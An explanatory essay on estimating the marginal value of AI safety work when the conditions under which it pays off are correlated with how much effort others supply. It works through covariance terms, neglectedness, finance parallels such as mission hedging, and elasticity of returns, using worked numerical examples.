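# How the value of AI safety work depends on the link between favourable conditions and other people's efforts

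## What it means for safety work to pay off only under certain conditions

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work that aims to reduce the chance of advanced AI systems causing serious harm. Much of it does good only under certain conditions, such as a government passing a law, rival states reaching an agreement, or AI development going slowly enough for companies to act on what researchers find. The same conditions often bring more people into safety work. Anyone estimating how much one more researcher or grant would achieve has to consider both facts together.

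Suppose a small team develops an auditing method that lets outsiders check whether an AI model has dangerous abilities its developer missed. Companies have little reason to submit to such an audit voluntarily, so the method matters mainly if a regulator requires audits. But the requirement would also create demand for auditors. Companies would have to pay for audits, governments would set up their own testing bodies, and within a few years fifty teams may be working on similar methods. If no such law passes, the small team may stay almost alone in its field, and hardly anyone will use its method.

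The team's method will have users in just those futures where many other teams are doing similar work, and their presence can make the method less or more valuable. If the fifty teams would find the same flaws in the same models, a fifty-first adds little. But if the fifty lack a common procedure, or the regulator accepts a finding only after several independent teams have reproduced it, the method is worth more with the other teams than without them. Even when the other teams lower the method's value, most of that value can still lie in the futures where they are present, because a method without users achieves almost nothing, however few competitors it has.

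### The terms

A *contribution* is a unit of safety work that one person, team or funder could add, such as a year of work on the auditing method. A *world* is one way the future might go, with a probability attached. For example, someone might give a 20 per cent chance to a world in which a major government requires audits by 2030. A *payoff condition* is a feature a world must have for a contribution to do much good, such as the legal requirement in the case of the auditing method.

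Payoff conditions may apply to large parts of the field. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a scenario in which researchers keep showing that AI models need further safeguards. ("P doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Without government enforcement, only the cautious companies adopt the safeguards, which slows them down, while reckless companies carry on as before. If that is right, enforcement is a payoff condition for much technical research. The argument is strongest for safeguards that slow a company down or cost it money, because companies don't need to be forced to adopt safeguards that also improve their products.

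A contribution can depend on several conditions at once. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, another post on the EA Forum, lists eight conditions behind the safety plan that Google published in April 2025 and points out that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all eight holding would be about 43 per cent. A contribution is more likely to pay off when any one of several conditions would be enough. The auditing method, for example, might find users either through a law or through insurers who refuse to cover a company without an audit, which is an easier condition to meet than a law alone.

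The *chance of use* is the probability, within a given world, that someone adopts a contribution and that it can have its effect. This can be below 100 per cent even where the payoff condition holds. For example, a regulator that requires audits may approve a rival method, so the team might estimate a 30 per cent chance of use in that world.

*Others' effort* is the relevant safety work that everyone else has supplied in a given world by the time that work is needed. For example, it might be fifty auditing teams in the world with the law and two in the world without it. *Marginal value* is the difference one more contribution makes, given what others do. If fifty teams would catch 95 of 100 dangerous flaws and fifty-one would catch 96, the marginal value of the fifty-first team is one flaw caught, even though the teams catch almost two each on average.

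Two efforts are *substitutes* when each lowers the marginal value of the other, as when two teams search the same model for the same flaws. They are *complements* when each raises the marginal value of the other, as when one team finds flaws and another can repair them. A contribution can be a substitute for some efforts and a complement to others. The auditing method is a substitute for other auditing methods, but it becomes more valuable with every inspector a government trains to carry out audits.

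### Correlation, reaction and influence

People who say that "plenty of others will be working on this by then" may be making any of three claims. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

Correlation is the claim that others will be working in the worlds where one's own work matters. It compares different worlds, and it would hold even if the small team had never started, because the law creates both the demand for audits and the fifty teams. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario where AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. In that scenario, there are no binding international agreements on transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world on a large scale), and the US government has made no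 major investment in safety research. A project that needs an international agreement would fail there, in a world where public money for safety is also scarce. If automation comes later, Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to have had more time to notice the risk and spend on it, leaving fewer great opportunities for anyone else. These are judgements about scenarios, and Forethought calls the note rough.

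Reaction is the claim that one's own work changes what others do. Here the right comparison is between the world with the contribution and the same world without it. If the small team publishes its method, a company that had meant to build one may cancel its project, leaving the total number of methods unchanged. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an EA Forum post, makes this argument about AI companies in general. Commercial incentives lead a company to spend a certain amount on safety, and outside work that resembles what the company would have done anyway mostly replaces that spending and adds little to the total. The post concludes that funders gain little from paying for work that an AI company might well produce by itself a couple of months later. Reactions can also add to the total effort, since a promising early result may attract researchers who would otherwise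 have worked on something else.

Influence is the claim that one's own work changes how likely the payoff condition is. A method that demonstrably works may help a law to pass, because legislators can see that companies would be able to comply. Influence can also be negative. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* predicts that governments will act mainly after visible failures, which it calls warning signs, so safety work that prevents small failures may make government action less likely. The post exempts research on how to verify a treaty and very ambitious research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because neither has much effect on how often warning signs appear or how visible they are. This argument rests on a deliberately simple model, and the post notes that with less safety work, small failures might come earlier and prompt repairs that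 prevent the large failure that might have led to a treaty.

The three claims imply quite different values for the auditing team's work. If there is only correlation, the team joins fifty others, and its value is whatever a fifty-first team adds. If another team drops out in response, there are still fifty, and the small team has mainly saved the other one the expense. If the team's work helped the law to pass, the team deserves some credit for the law's effects, including the other fifty teams' audits. Someone who reasons that "others will be there anyway, so my work will only displace theirs" has moved from correlation to reaction without evidence.

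### Neglectedness and what it counts

The usual way to allow for other people's effort is to ask how neglected a problem is. *Neglectedness* means how little work a problem receives, and people use it as a sign that extra work will achieve more. It is one of three factors in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which is used to decide which problems deserve more money or labour. According to the EA Forum's entry on the framework, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014.

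The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted the quantitative version. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses three factors. Scale, its name for importance, is how good it would be to solve the whole problem. Solvability, its name for tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many resources already go to the problem, and in the formal version it is the percentage by which one extra person or dollar increases the total. One more person is a 1 per cent increase for a field of 100 people and a 0.01 per cent increase for a field of 10,000. Multiplying the three factors gives the good that one extra person or dollar does.

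The case for counting neglectedness rests on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of work tends to achieve less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of total effort buys about the same amount of progress. It warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, since a field may be empty because the problem is hopeless. The essay *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that the framework gives the factor too much weight.

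Work that matters later raises a separate difficulty. 80,000 Hours asks how many people or dollars go to a problem "currently". This is an unconditional measure, a single figure that does not depend on which future comes about. It works well enough for a charity that hands out bed nets this year, because the spending and the benefit occur in the same period and the same state of the world. But the auditing method will have its effect years from now, if at all, and only in some futures.

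Suppose 100 people work on auditing methods today, and the number will rise to 10,000 if a law requires audits but stay at 100 otherwise. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness and one with 10,000 scores 4. If the methods will be used only if the law passes, today's head count makes auditing look a hundred times more neglected than it will be when they are used.

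Forecasting the average future head count does not fix this. With a 20 per cent chance of the law, the average is 2,080 people, which matches neither world and is just over a fifth of the head count in the world with the law. The solution is to count effort separately in each world and pair it with the chance that the work is used in that world. Even then, a hundredfold rise in head count cuts the value of extra work a hundredfold only if the efforts are substitutes, returns are logarithmic and the rest of the problem stays the same.

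80,000 Hours acknowledges part of the difficulty. It says it has no general way to allow for problems that will receive much more effort in future than others, and suggests that people try to consider where resources are heading as well as where they are now. That helps account for growth over time, but a single growth forecast still combines two cases, one with the law and one without it.

It is also hard to decide whom to count. Groups that never describe their work as AI safety may still solve part of the problem, which 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. It usually leaves this effort out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it under solvability instead, because extra direct work will achieve less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an EA Forum post, argues that academic research already overlaps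 with safety work and that academics may in time do far more of it than the effective altruism movement does. In the auditing case, indirect effort might come from accountancy firms, security companies and AI developers' compliance departments. Most of them would have no reason to work on auditing without a law, so the correction for indirect effort must also differ between worlds with the law and worlds without it.

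### Where the idea came from

The practice of counting effort world by world grew out of a discussion about timing. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the value of work against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) depends heavily on when people do it. In one of his examples, a person spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer, and may learn afterwards that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

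Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about when AI will arrive to Ord's discussion. If it arrives early, only people working now can have prepared for it, whereas many others will have time to prepare for a late arrival. He therefore compared the total resources that each version of the problem would receive "conditional on it being the relevant one", rather than the number of people working now. He treated this correlation between scenarios and resources separately from how other people react to a contribution. One of his models assumes that a contribution leaves everyone else's effort unchanged, which he thought inaccurate but useful, and another assumes that work done today leads to more work later.

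In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which raises the value of direct work done now. He also expects the range of AI regulation that people seriously consider to be very different by 2035. A later arrival of AI would therefore change both the conditions under which safety work pays off and the number of people doing it. The worlds in Cotton-Barratt's models differ in when AI arrives, but his way of counting applies equally to worlds that differ in whether a regulator requires audits.

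## Calculating expected value when conditions and others' effort are correlated

To find the expected value of a contribution, one estimates how much good it would do in each world, multiplies that by the world's probability and adds up the results. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, recommends the same procedure, at least in theory, to people who are unsure when advanced AI will arrive: they should weigh the effect of their actions across all possible arrival dates by how likely each date is. Within a single world, the good a contribution does is its chance of use times its marginal value. If p is the probability of a world, c the chance of use there and m the marginal value there, the expected value is

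V = p₁c₁m₁ + p₂c₂m₂ + …

with one term for each world.

Cotton-Barratt used a shorter formula, v = p × m, in his comparison of early and late AI, where m included a factor for how relevant today's work would be. Keeping the chance of use separate makes it easier to see how that chance changes with other people's effort. The marginal value should also reflect the stakes. If an unsafe AI system would do twice as much damage in one world as in another, preventing it is worth twice as much there. The examples below assume equal stakes in every world.

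### The correlation term

It is tempting to estimate the average chance of use and the average marginal value separately, and then multiply them. Let E[ ] stand for an average over all worlds, weighted by their probabilities. The shortcut gives E[c]E[m], but the correct value is E[cm], the average of the products. The gap between the two is the covariance of c and m:

Cov(c, m) = E[(c − E[c])(m − E[m])]

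In each world, one takes the amount by which c lies above or below its average, does the same for m, and multiplies the two amounts. The covariance is the average of these products. Multiplying out the brackets gives E[cm], minus E[c]E[m] twice, plus E[c]E[m] once. That leaves E[cm] − E[c]E[m], so

E[cm] = E[c]E[m] + Cov(c, m)

The first term on the right is what the contribution would be worth if its chance of use were uncorrelated with its marginal value. The second, the correlation term, is negative if people are most likely to use the contribution in the worlds where it adds least, as when a law creates demand for audits but also brings in fifty rival teams. It is positive if the chance of use and the marginal value rise together, which can happen when efforts are complements.

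With only two worlds, the covariance simplifies to p₁p₂(c₁ − c₂)(m₁ − m₂). It is zero if either the chance of use, c, or the marginal value, m, is the same in both worlds. For given differences in c and m, it is largest in magnitude when the two worlds are equally likely.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two possible future worlds. In the coordinated world, the major governments agree on binding rules for advanced AI, and in the uncoordinated world they don't. Someone is considering contributing one researcher-year. With logarithmic returns, its marginal value is one divided by the number of researcher-years that others supply, so a marginal value of 0.01 means the extra year adds 1 per cent to the total. The numbers are invented for illustration.

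| World | Probability | Chance of use | Others' effort (researcher-years) | Marginal value | Probability × chance of use × marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 900 | 0.0011 | 0.00027 |
| Uncoordinated | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.00070 |

The expected value is the sum of the last column, 0.00097. The shortcut multiplies the average chance of use, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, by the average marginal value, 0.3 × 0.0011 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.00733. This gives 0.00227, about 2.35 times the correct value. The correlation term, −0.00131, accounts for the difference.

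The shortcut fails because it combines the high chance of use in one world with the high marginal value in the other. Most of the 0.31 chance of use comes from the coordinated world, where an extra year adds little, while almost all of the 0.00733 marginal value comes from the uncoordinated world, where the work will probably go unused.

About 72 per cent of the expected value comes from the uncoordinated world, mainly because that world is more than twice as likely as the coordinated one. The contribution has only a 10 per cent chance of being used without coordination and is eight times as likely to be used with it. But others also put in nine times as much effort when there is coordination, so the contribution is worth nearly the same whichever world occurs (0.00089 with coordination and 0.001 without).

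This result depends heavily on the 10 per cent chance that the method would be used without coordination. If that chance were below about 4 per cent, most of the value would lie in the coordinated world, even though many others would be working there. At 1 per cent, the coordinated world would account for 79 per cent of the value. A team developing an auditing method should therefore consider carefully whether anyone, such as an insurer or a cautious company, would use it without a law. A difference of a few percentage points in that chance can change which world the team should plan for.

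Contributions with the same average chance of use can differ greatly in value. A safety tool with a 31 per cent chance of use in both worlds is worth 0.00227, because its correlation term is zero. A tool with no chance of use in the coordinated world and a 44 per cent chance in the uncoordinated one also averages 31 per cent, but it is worth 0.0031. This is more than three times the value of the contribution in the table.

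### Averaging effort first

Another shortcut is to divide the average chance of use by the average effort. In the example, others supply 0.3 × 900 + 0.7 × 100 = 340 researcher-years on average, and 0.31 divided by 340 is 0.00091. This is only 6 per cent below the correct value because two large errors happen to nearly cancel.

One error is the missing correlation term, which makes the result 2.35 times too high. The other comes from averaging effort before converting it into marginal value. One over the average effort is 0.0029, but the average marginal value is 0.0073, about two and a half times as much. This is because 1/effort falls steeply when effort is low and flattens out as effort grows, so moving from 100 researcher-years to 340 loses far more marginal value than moving from 900 to 340 gains. By Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, the average of 1/effort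 is greater than one over the average effort whenever effort varies.

With other numbers, the two errors no longer cancel. If the contribution has a 31 per cent chance of being used in each world, the correct value is 0.00227, but the shortcut still gives 0.00091, less than half of that. If nobody would use the contribution without coordination, the correct value is 0.00027 and the shortcut gives 0.00071, more than two and a half times the correct value.

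Cotton-Barratt noticed the problem with averaging effort first. He points out that his comparison should use the expected value of 1/resources for each case, rather than total resources.

The same problem arises within a single world, because nobody knows exactly how much work others will do. Suppose the 900 researcher-years in the coordinated world are the average of two equally likely figures, 300 and 1,500. The average marginal value in that world is then 0.002 instead of 0.0011. This raises the expected value of the contribution from 0.00097 to 0.00118, and the coordinated world's share of it from 28 to 41 per cent. Uncertainty about other people's effort is therefore a reason to value one's own work more highly, as long as the chance of use is the same whether others supply 300 years or 1,500. If the chance differs, the two cases should be treated as separate worlds, each with its own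 row in the table. The size of the effect also depends on the returns curve. Cotton-Barratt warns that the assumption of logarithmic returns did "quite a bit of work" in his models and that a different rate could change his conclusions.

### The parallel in finance and cost-benefit analysis

Economists make a similar correction when they value investments. An extra dollar matters less to people when they are richer, so an asset that pays out mainly in good times is worth less than one that pays the same amount on average but mainly in bad times. This is why people buy fire insurance, which pays out after a loss, even though they expect to pay in more than they get back.

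Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, use the standard formula for this, which comes from the consumption-based capital asset pricing model. For a benefit B at one future date, and leaving aside the discount for having to wait, the value today is

E[B × u′(C)] / u′(C₀)

Here C is society's consumption at that date, C₀ is its consumption now, and u′ is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The numerator is the average of a product, like E[cm], with the benefit replacing the chance of use and marginal utility replacing marginal value. It also splits into a product of averages plus a covariance.

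Economists usually include the covariance in the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future benefits. The rate is r = r_f + βπ, where r_f is the rate for a riskless investment and π is the extra return that investors demand for taking on the risk of the whole economy. Beta (β) is the percentage by which the investment's benefit rises when total consumption rises by 1 per cent. Dietz and colleagues give historical US figures of about 1.6 per cent for r_f and 4.8 percentage points for π. The discount rate is therefore 1.6 per cent for an asset with a beta of 0 and 11.2 per cent for one with a beta of 2. If both are expected to pay $100 in ten years, the first is worth about $85 today and the second about $35.

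Dietz and colleagues estimated the beta of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by running 50,000 simulations of a well-known model of the climate and the economy, varying ten uncertain quantities. They found a beta close to 1 for benefits up to about a hundred years away. Some earlier economists had thought it was negative, because they saw emission cuts as a kind of insurance, most useful in futures where climate damage had made everyone poorer. The main reason for the positive beta was uncertainty about technological progress. In futures with fast progress, people are richer, but they also emit more, so the climate warms more and each cut in emissions prevents more damage. Emission cuts therefore tend to bring the largest benefits when people are already well off, much as the contribution in the worked example is most likely to find users when many others are already at work.

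They also find that a higher beta raises both the discount rate and the expected benefit, because benefits that rise with consumption gain more from economic growth. With historical growth rates, the second effect is larger, so the total value of emission cuts rises with beta. Something similar can happen with safety work. Suppose the chance of use in the coordinated world rises from 0.8 to 1. The correlation term falls from −0.00131 to −0.00168, yet the expected value increases from 0.00097 to 0.00103, since a better chance of use in one world can't make the contribution worse. A strongly negative correlation term is therefore a reason to correct an estimate that left it out, but it doesn't show that the work is a bad choice.

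### Mission hedging

Charitable foundations can use the same mathematics to decide how to invest. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2015) considers a foundation that fights a harmful activity and can buy shares in a company that profits from it. She argues that the foundation may do more good by buying extra shares, a strategy she calls mission hedging. If the activity spreads, the shares rise in value, and the foundation has more money when it needs it most.

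An anti-smoking campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people per dollar when there are more smokers. Suppose a foundation runs such campaigns, and smoking is equally likely to spread or decline. Each $100 of campaigning helps two people quit if smoking spreads and one if it declines. If the foundation invests in an ordinary fund, its investment will be worth $1,000 either way, which would help 20 people or 10, an average of 15. If it buys tobacco shares instead, they will be worth $1,500 if smoking spreads and $400 if it declines. That is only $950 on average, but it would help 30 people or 4, an average of 17.

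Roth Tran derives this with the identity used above for c and m. The gain from moving money from one asset to another is the covariance between the difference in their returns and the value of an extra dollar to the foundation, plus the product of the averages of those two quantities. She traces the underlying idea in cost-benefit analysis to Jack Hirshleifer, who argued in 1966 that governments evaluating projects should take into account that money is worth more in some circumstances than in others.

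*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* describes mission hedging as one version of a wider strategy of having more money in the worlds where money does more good, whether or not things are going badly in them. *A preliminary model of mission correlated investing* points out that Roth Tran's result implies only that a foundation should do more than zero hedging, and the right amount could be anywhere from a small share of its wealth to all of it. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* applies such a model to shares in AI companies, which should rise if AI advances quickly, and concludes against buying them as a hedge. A positive covariance is worth having, but an investor may have to accept a lower return or more risk to get it.

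### Where the parallel breaks down

The formula for pricing financial assets assumes that an extra dollar is always worth less to a richer society. But extra safety work may be worth more when others do more, if the efforts are complements. In that case, the correlation term changes sign.

The formula also assumes that the investment is too small to affect the economy around it. Roth Tran's basic model likewise assumes that the foundation's purchases don't change how much of the harmful activity takes place, though she later drops this assumption. A safety team in a field of a hundred people can't safely assume the same, because its work may lead others to join or leave, or help a law to pass, which would change the probabilities and efforts in the table.

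Investors can also estimate covariances from long records, such as the about 150 years of US market history that Dietz and colleagues use. But governments will either coordinate on advanced AI or fail to, so nobody will be able to compare how many people worked on safety in each case. The numbers in a table like the one above have to come from judgement and partial evidence, such as how much a field grew after an earlier law.

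Lastly, unlike an investor who can sell shares and use the money elsewhere, a researcher who has spent three years on a method for legally required audits can't get those years back if the law fails. A funder can hold money in reserve, so one who expects to learn which conditions will arise may prefer to wait, although some work can't be done at short notice.

### Assuming a favourable world

People whose work needs a particular condition often plan as though the condition will hold. In the worked example, someone who assumes coordination will value the contribution at 0.00089. But coordination has only a 30 per cent probability, so that world contributes only 0.00027 to the expected value. The error grows with every further assumption. A project might need a domestic law, an international agreement and a delay of several years in AI development. If each has a 30 per cent chance and they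 are independent, the probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so a planner who takes them for granted overvalues the project by a factor of 37. If the three tend to occur together, the probability is higher, but it can't exceed 30 per cent.

Sometimes the probability can be ignored. If two auditing methods are both useless without a law, the one that would do more good with the law is the better choice, whether the law has a 3 per cent or a 90 per cent chance, because the probability multiplies both values equally. The probability does matter if one of the options also works in other worlds. Suppose project A is certain to be used in the coordinated world and has no chance of use in the other, while project B has a 40 per cent chance of use in both. In the coordinated world, A is two and a half times as valuable as B. Over both worlds, A is worth 0.00033 and B is worth 0.00293,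 almost nine times as much.

The calculation must also use the right probability, which Cotton-Barratt specifies as the absolute probability of facing a problem, not the probability given that humanity gets far enough to face it. For example, if an international agreement has a 30 per cent chance provided that no catastrophe happens first, and a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening first, the agreement's absolute probability is 24 per cent.

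Another mistake is to count neglectedness twice, by applying a bonus for it to a marginal value that already reflects it. The marginal value of 0.01 in the uncoordinated world is high because so few people work there. If the bonus, like the marginal value, is proportional to 1/effort, one unit of work in the uncoordinated world appears 81 times as valuable as in the coordinated one, instead of nine times, before accounting for the chance that the work is used. The uncoordinated world's share of the expected value then rises from 72 to 96 per cent.

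A team can also double count rivals when it estimates the chance that its work will be used. If it lowers that chance because the regulator may choose a rival's method, it should base the marginal value on the case where the regulator chooses the team's. Otherwise it discounts the work twice for the same rivals.

The number of people working on a problem can be a misleading guide to marginal impact, even when the calculation counts it only once. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that marginal impact rises with neglectedness more slowly than diminishing returns would suggest. It adds that the link gets weaker the more other funders share one's values, because such funders will already have moved money towards the best opportunities. This argument applies less to differences between possible worlds, because funders can move money from a crowded problem to a neglected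 one but not from a world with a law to a world without one.

### "Playing to your outs"

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* nevertheless gives a good argument for concentrating on some worlds and neglecting others. It uses the logistic success curve, an S-shaped relation between safety effort and the probability of success, P. On this curve, a little extra effort raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 per cent. The same effort therefore raises P about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced world as in one where success or failure is almost certain.

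Optimists should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and pessimists on worlds that are better. The post distinguishes choosing to work on a world from believing it is likely, since an optimist can prepare for a bad scenario without thinking it probable. But probability still affects the choice. Other things being equal, extra work is worth more in the hopeless-looking world if that world is more than 25 times as likely as the balanced one.

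*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gives pessimists similar advice, using an analogy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card, or a mistake by the opponent, that could still save a losing player. Players who are far behind should identify their outs and play as if one will come up, even if that is unlikely, because how they play makes no difference in games they would lose anyway. In the formula, worlds where cm is zero regardless of one's actions add nothing to the value of any option.

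Someone who thinks an early arrival of AI would almost certainly end in catastrophe will expect most of the worlds where humanity survives to be ones where AI arrives late. Delaney lists this as a reason to work on late scenarios. He also lists neglectedness, but as a reason to prefer early scenarios, where fewer people get the chance to help. The argument from survival is incomplete, because humanity might survive in some late worlds without any extra help. A contribution matters only in worlds where it could change the outcome, and these may be only a small part of the worlds that turn out well.

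The post about outs replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for the institute on April Fools' Day 2022. The reply treats most of the announcement as serious despite its date. Yudkowsky thought humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI, and he warned people against responding by assuming a world where their own plan works. He thought people rarely stop at one such assumption. In his view, they also assume away each new unwelcome fact, and soon they are planning for a world with almost no chance of being real. He thought anyone could get away with one such assumption at most, and he expected good luck to help mainly people who had kept preparing for the world as it appeared to be.

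*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the warning and recommends the same strategy under a more encouraging name. It distinguishes assumptions that are merely comfortable from conditions that any successful plan requires. If every route to safety needs an international agreement, it makes sense to work on what the agreement would require, even if it looks unlikely. Here too, the probability doesn't affect the comparison, provided there is no other route.

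Several commenters on the post doubted that anyone could know this. A card player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody has a list of all the ways AI development could go well. Someone who plans for the two or three outs they can think of may spoil others they haven't noticed. The formula shows the same danger, since the marginal value can be negative in some worlds. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that we are in a world where an aggressive campaign for a treaty does 0.001 units of good. In all other worlds it does 0.0005 units of harm, because it turns governments against milder rules. A planner who considers only the first world will count a gain of 0.001, although the expected value over all worlds is −0.00005.

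## How the value of extra work changes as others do more

The worked example assumes logarithmic returns, so nine times as much effort by others makes an extra researcher-year worth a ninth as much. If returns diminish more slowly, an extra year loses less of its value in a crowded world, and the coordinated world can become the more important one. With some returns curves, other people's effort even makes an extra year more valuable.

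### Logarithmic returns and unknown difficulty

One argument for logarithmic returns starts from uncertainty about how difficult a problem is. Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture or designing an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that spending D units of resources solves it and spending any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test for this level of uncertainty, he suggests that there should be no X for which one is more than 30 per cent confident that D lies between X and 10X.

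Suppose a reliable auditing method could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to develop, with a 25 per cent chance for each factor of ten (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on). If x is the lowest plausible difficulty, y the highest and z the total effort, the chance that people solve the problem is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 25 per cent for 100 researcher-years, about 33 per cent for 200 and 40 per cent for 400, so each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. The marginal value is the slope of this curve:

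1 / (z × ln(y/x))

An extra researcher-year makes the difference only if the problem's difficulty, D, lies between z, the number of researcher-years others contribute, and z + 1. The probability of this is about 0.0011 when z is 100 and 0.00012, a ninth as much, when z is 900. It falls because going from 100 years to 101 extends the range of difficulties people can handle by 1 per cent, while going from 900 to 901 extends it by only 0.11 per cent.

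The width of the range of a problem's possible difficulty affects the value of extra work much less than the amount of effort does. Cotton-Barratt therefore left the width out of the simple models in his 2015 comparison of early and late AI. Even if one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and another's only three, the relative value of work on them would change by at most a factor of two.

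Someone comparing future worlds should count the possibility that other people will solve the problem, leaving nothing for an extra year of work to do. If people have already put in z units of work and failed, the easier difficulties are ruled out and the next unit's chance of success rises to 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the auditing example, this gives 0.0014 after 100 researcher-years and 0.00024 after 900, so the crowded world looks only six times worse instead of nine. But these figures assume that the earlier work failed, and someone planning today doesn't know that 900 researcher-years will fail. They may well be enough to solve the problem.

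Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. When an approach fails, it can be difficult to tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. If fifty teams have failed with similar methods, a team with a different idea may have better prospects than their combined effort suggests.

Logarithmic returns are a poor guide when people know more about a task's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines an unknown part with a predictable, repetitive part of difficulty 1,000. The first 1,000 units of work can't finish it, however easy the unknown part is. Suppose a system for checking compliance with an AI treaty takes at least 500 researcher-years of routine work on equipment for data centres. An extra year of work might complete the system in the coordinated world, where others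 supply 900 researcher-years, but not in the uncoordinated world, where they supply 100. All of the extra year's value therefore comes from the coordinated world.

Cotton-Barratt also describes the reverse case, in which a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units of effort and people are unsure whether a quicker one exists. Returns are roughly logarithmic until total effort approaches 100,000 units, when extra work suddenly becomes much more likely to finish the job.

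AI safety also contains many separate problems, and solving some is useful even if others remain open. Cotton-Barratt argues that such fields have roughly logarithmic returns too, if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and harder problems aren't systematically more beneficial to solve. Solving problems of difficulty around 100 takes ten times as much work as solving a similar number of difficulty around 10, for about the same benefit. If people start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in total effort therefore produces roughly the same amount of progress. He expects this pattern to break down near the beginning and end of a field.

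### Elasticity and the break-even point

Logarithmic returns are one case of a more general formula for marginal value,

m = E^(−a)

where E is others' effort and a is the elasticity. When others' effort rises by 1 per cent, marginal value falls by about a per cent. If a is 0, an extra year is worth the same however many people are at work. If a is 0.5, total progress grows with the square root of effort, so doubling progress takes four times the work. Returns are logarithmic if a is 1, and if a is greater than 1, total progress approaches a ceiling that no amount of work can exceed.

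In the worked example, probability times chance of use is 0.24 in the coordinated world and 0.07 in the uncoordinated one, a ratio of 3.43 in favour of coordination. Nine times as much effort reduces marginal value by a factor of 9^a. The two worlds contribute equally when 9^a equals 3.43, which gives

a = ln(3.43) / ln(9) ≈ 0.56

Above 0.56 the uncoordinated world matters more, and below it the coordinated world does.

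| Elasticity | Fall in marginal value when effort rises ninefold | Coordinated world's share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 77% |
| 0.5 (square-root returns) | 3 times | 53% |
| 0.56 | 3.4 times | 50% |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | 9 times | 28% |
| 2 | 81 times | 4% |

The break-even elasticity depends on the other numbers. It rises to 1.6 if the chance of use without coordination is 1 per cent instead of 10, and falls to 0.27 if coordination brings in a hundred times as much effort instead of nine times.

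Historical evidence on how returns diminish comes mainly from counting discoveries. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, since each doubling of resources takes the same time and yields the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt sees a similar pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he accepts that it may have other causes besides a shortage of easy discoveries. According to the essay *Most problems don't differ dramatically in tractability (under certain assumptions)*, mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has been growing roughly exponentially.

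The steady rates of discovery that Rescher and others report are evidence against an elasticity of 0.5 in the fields they studied, but don't show whether it is 0.9 or 1. Suppose resources grow by 3 per cent a year for fifty years. With an elasticity of 1, the number of discoveries per year stays constant. With 0.9 it rises by only 16 per cent, which would be hard to notice among changes in what counts as a discovery. With 0.5 it roughly doubles, which should be visible.

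Young fields may be different. Cotton-Barratt reports that Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in new ones. These relations correspond to elasticities of 1 and 0.5. The break-even point lies between them, so the answer to the worked example depends on whether AI safety counts as a mature field or a new one. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

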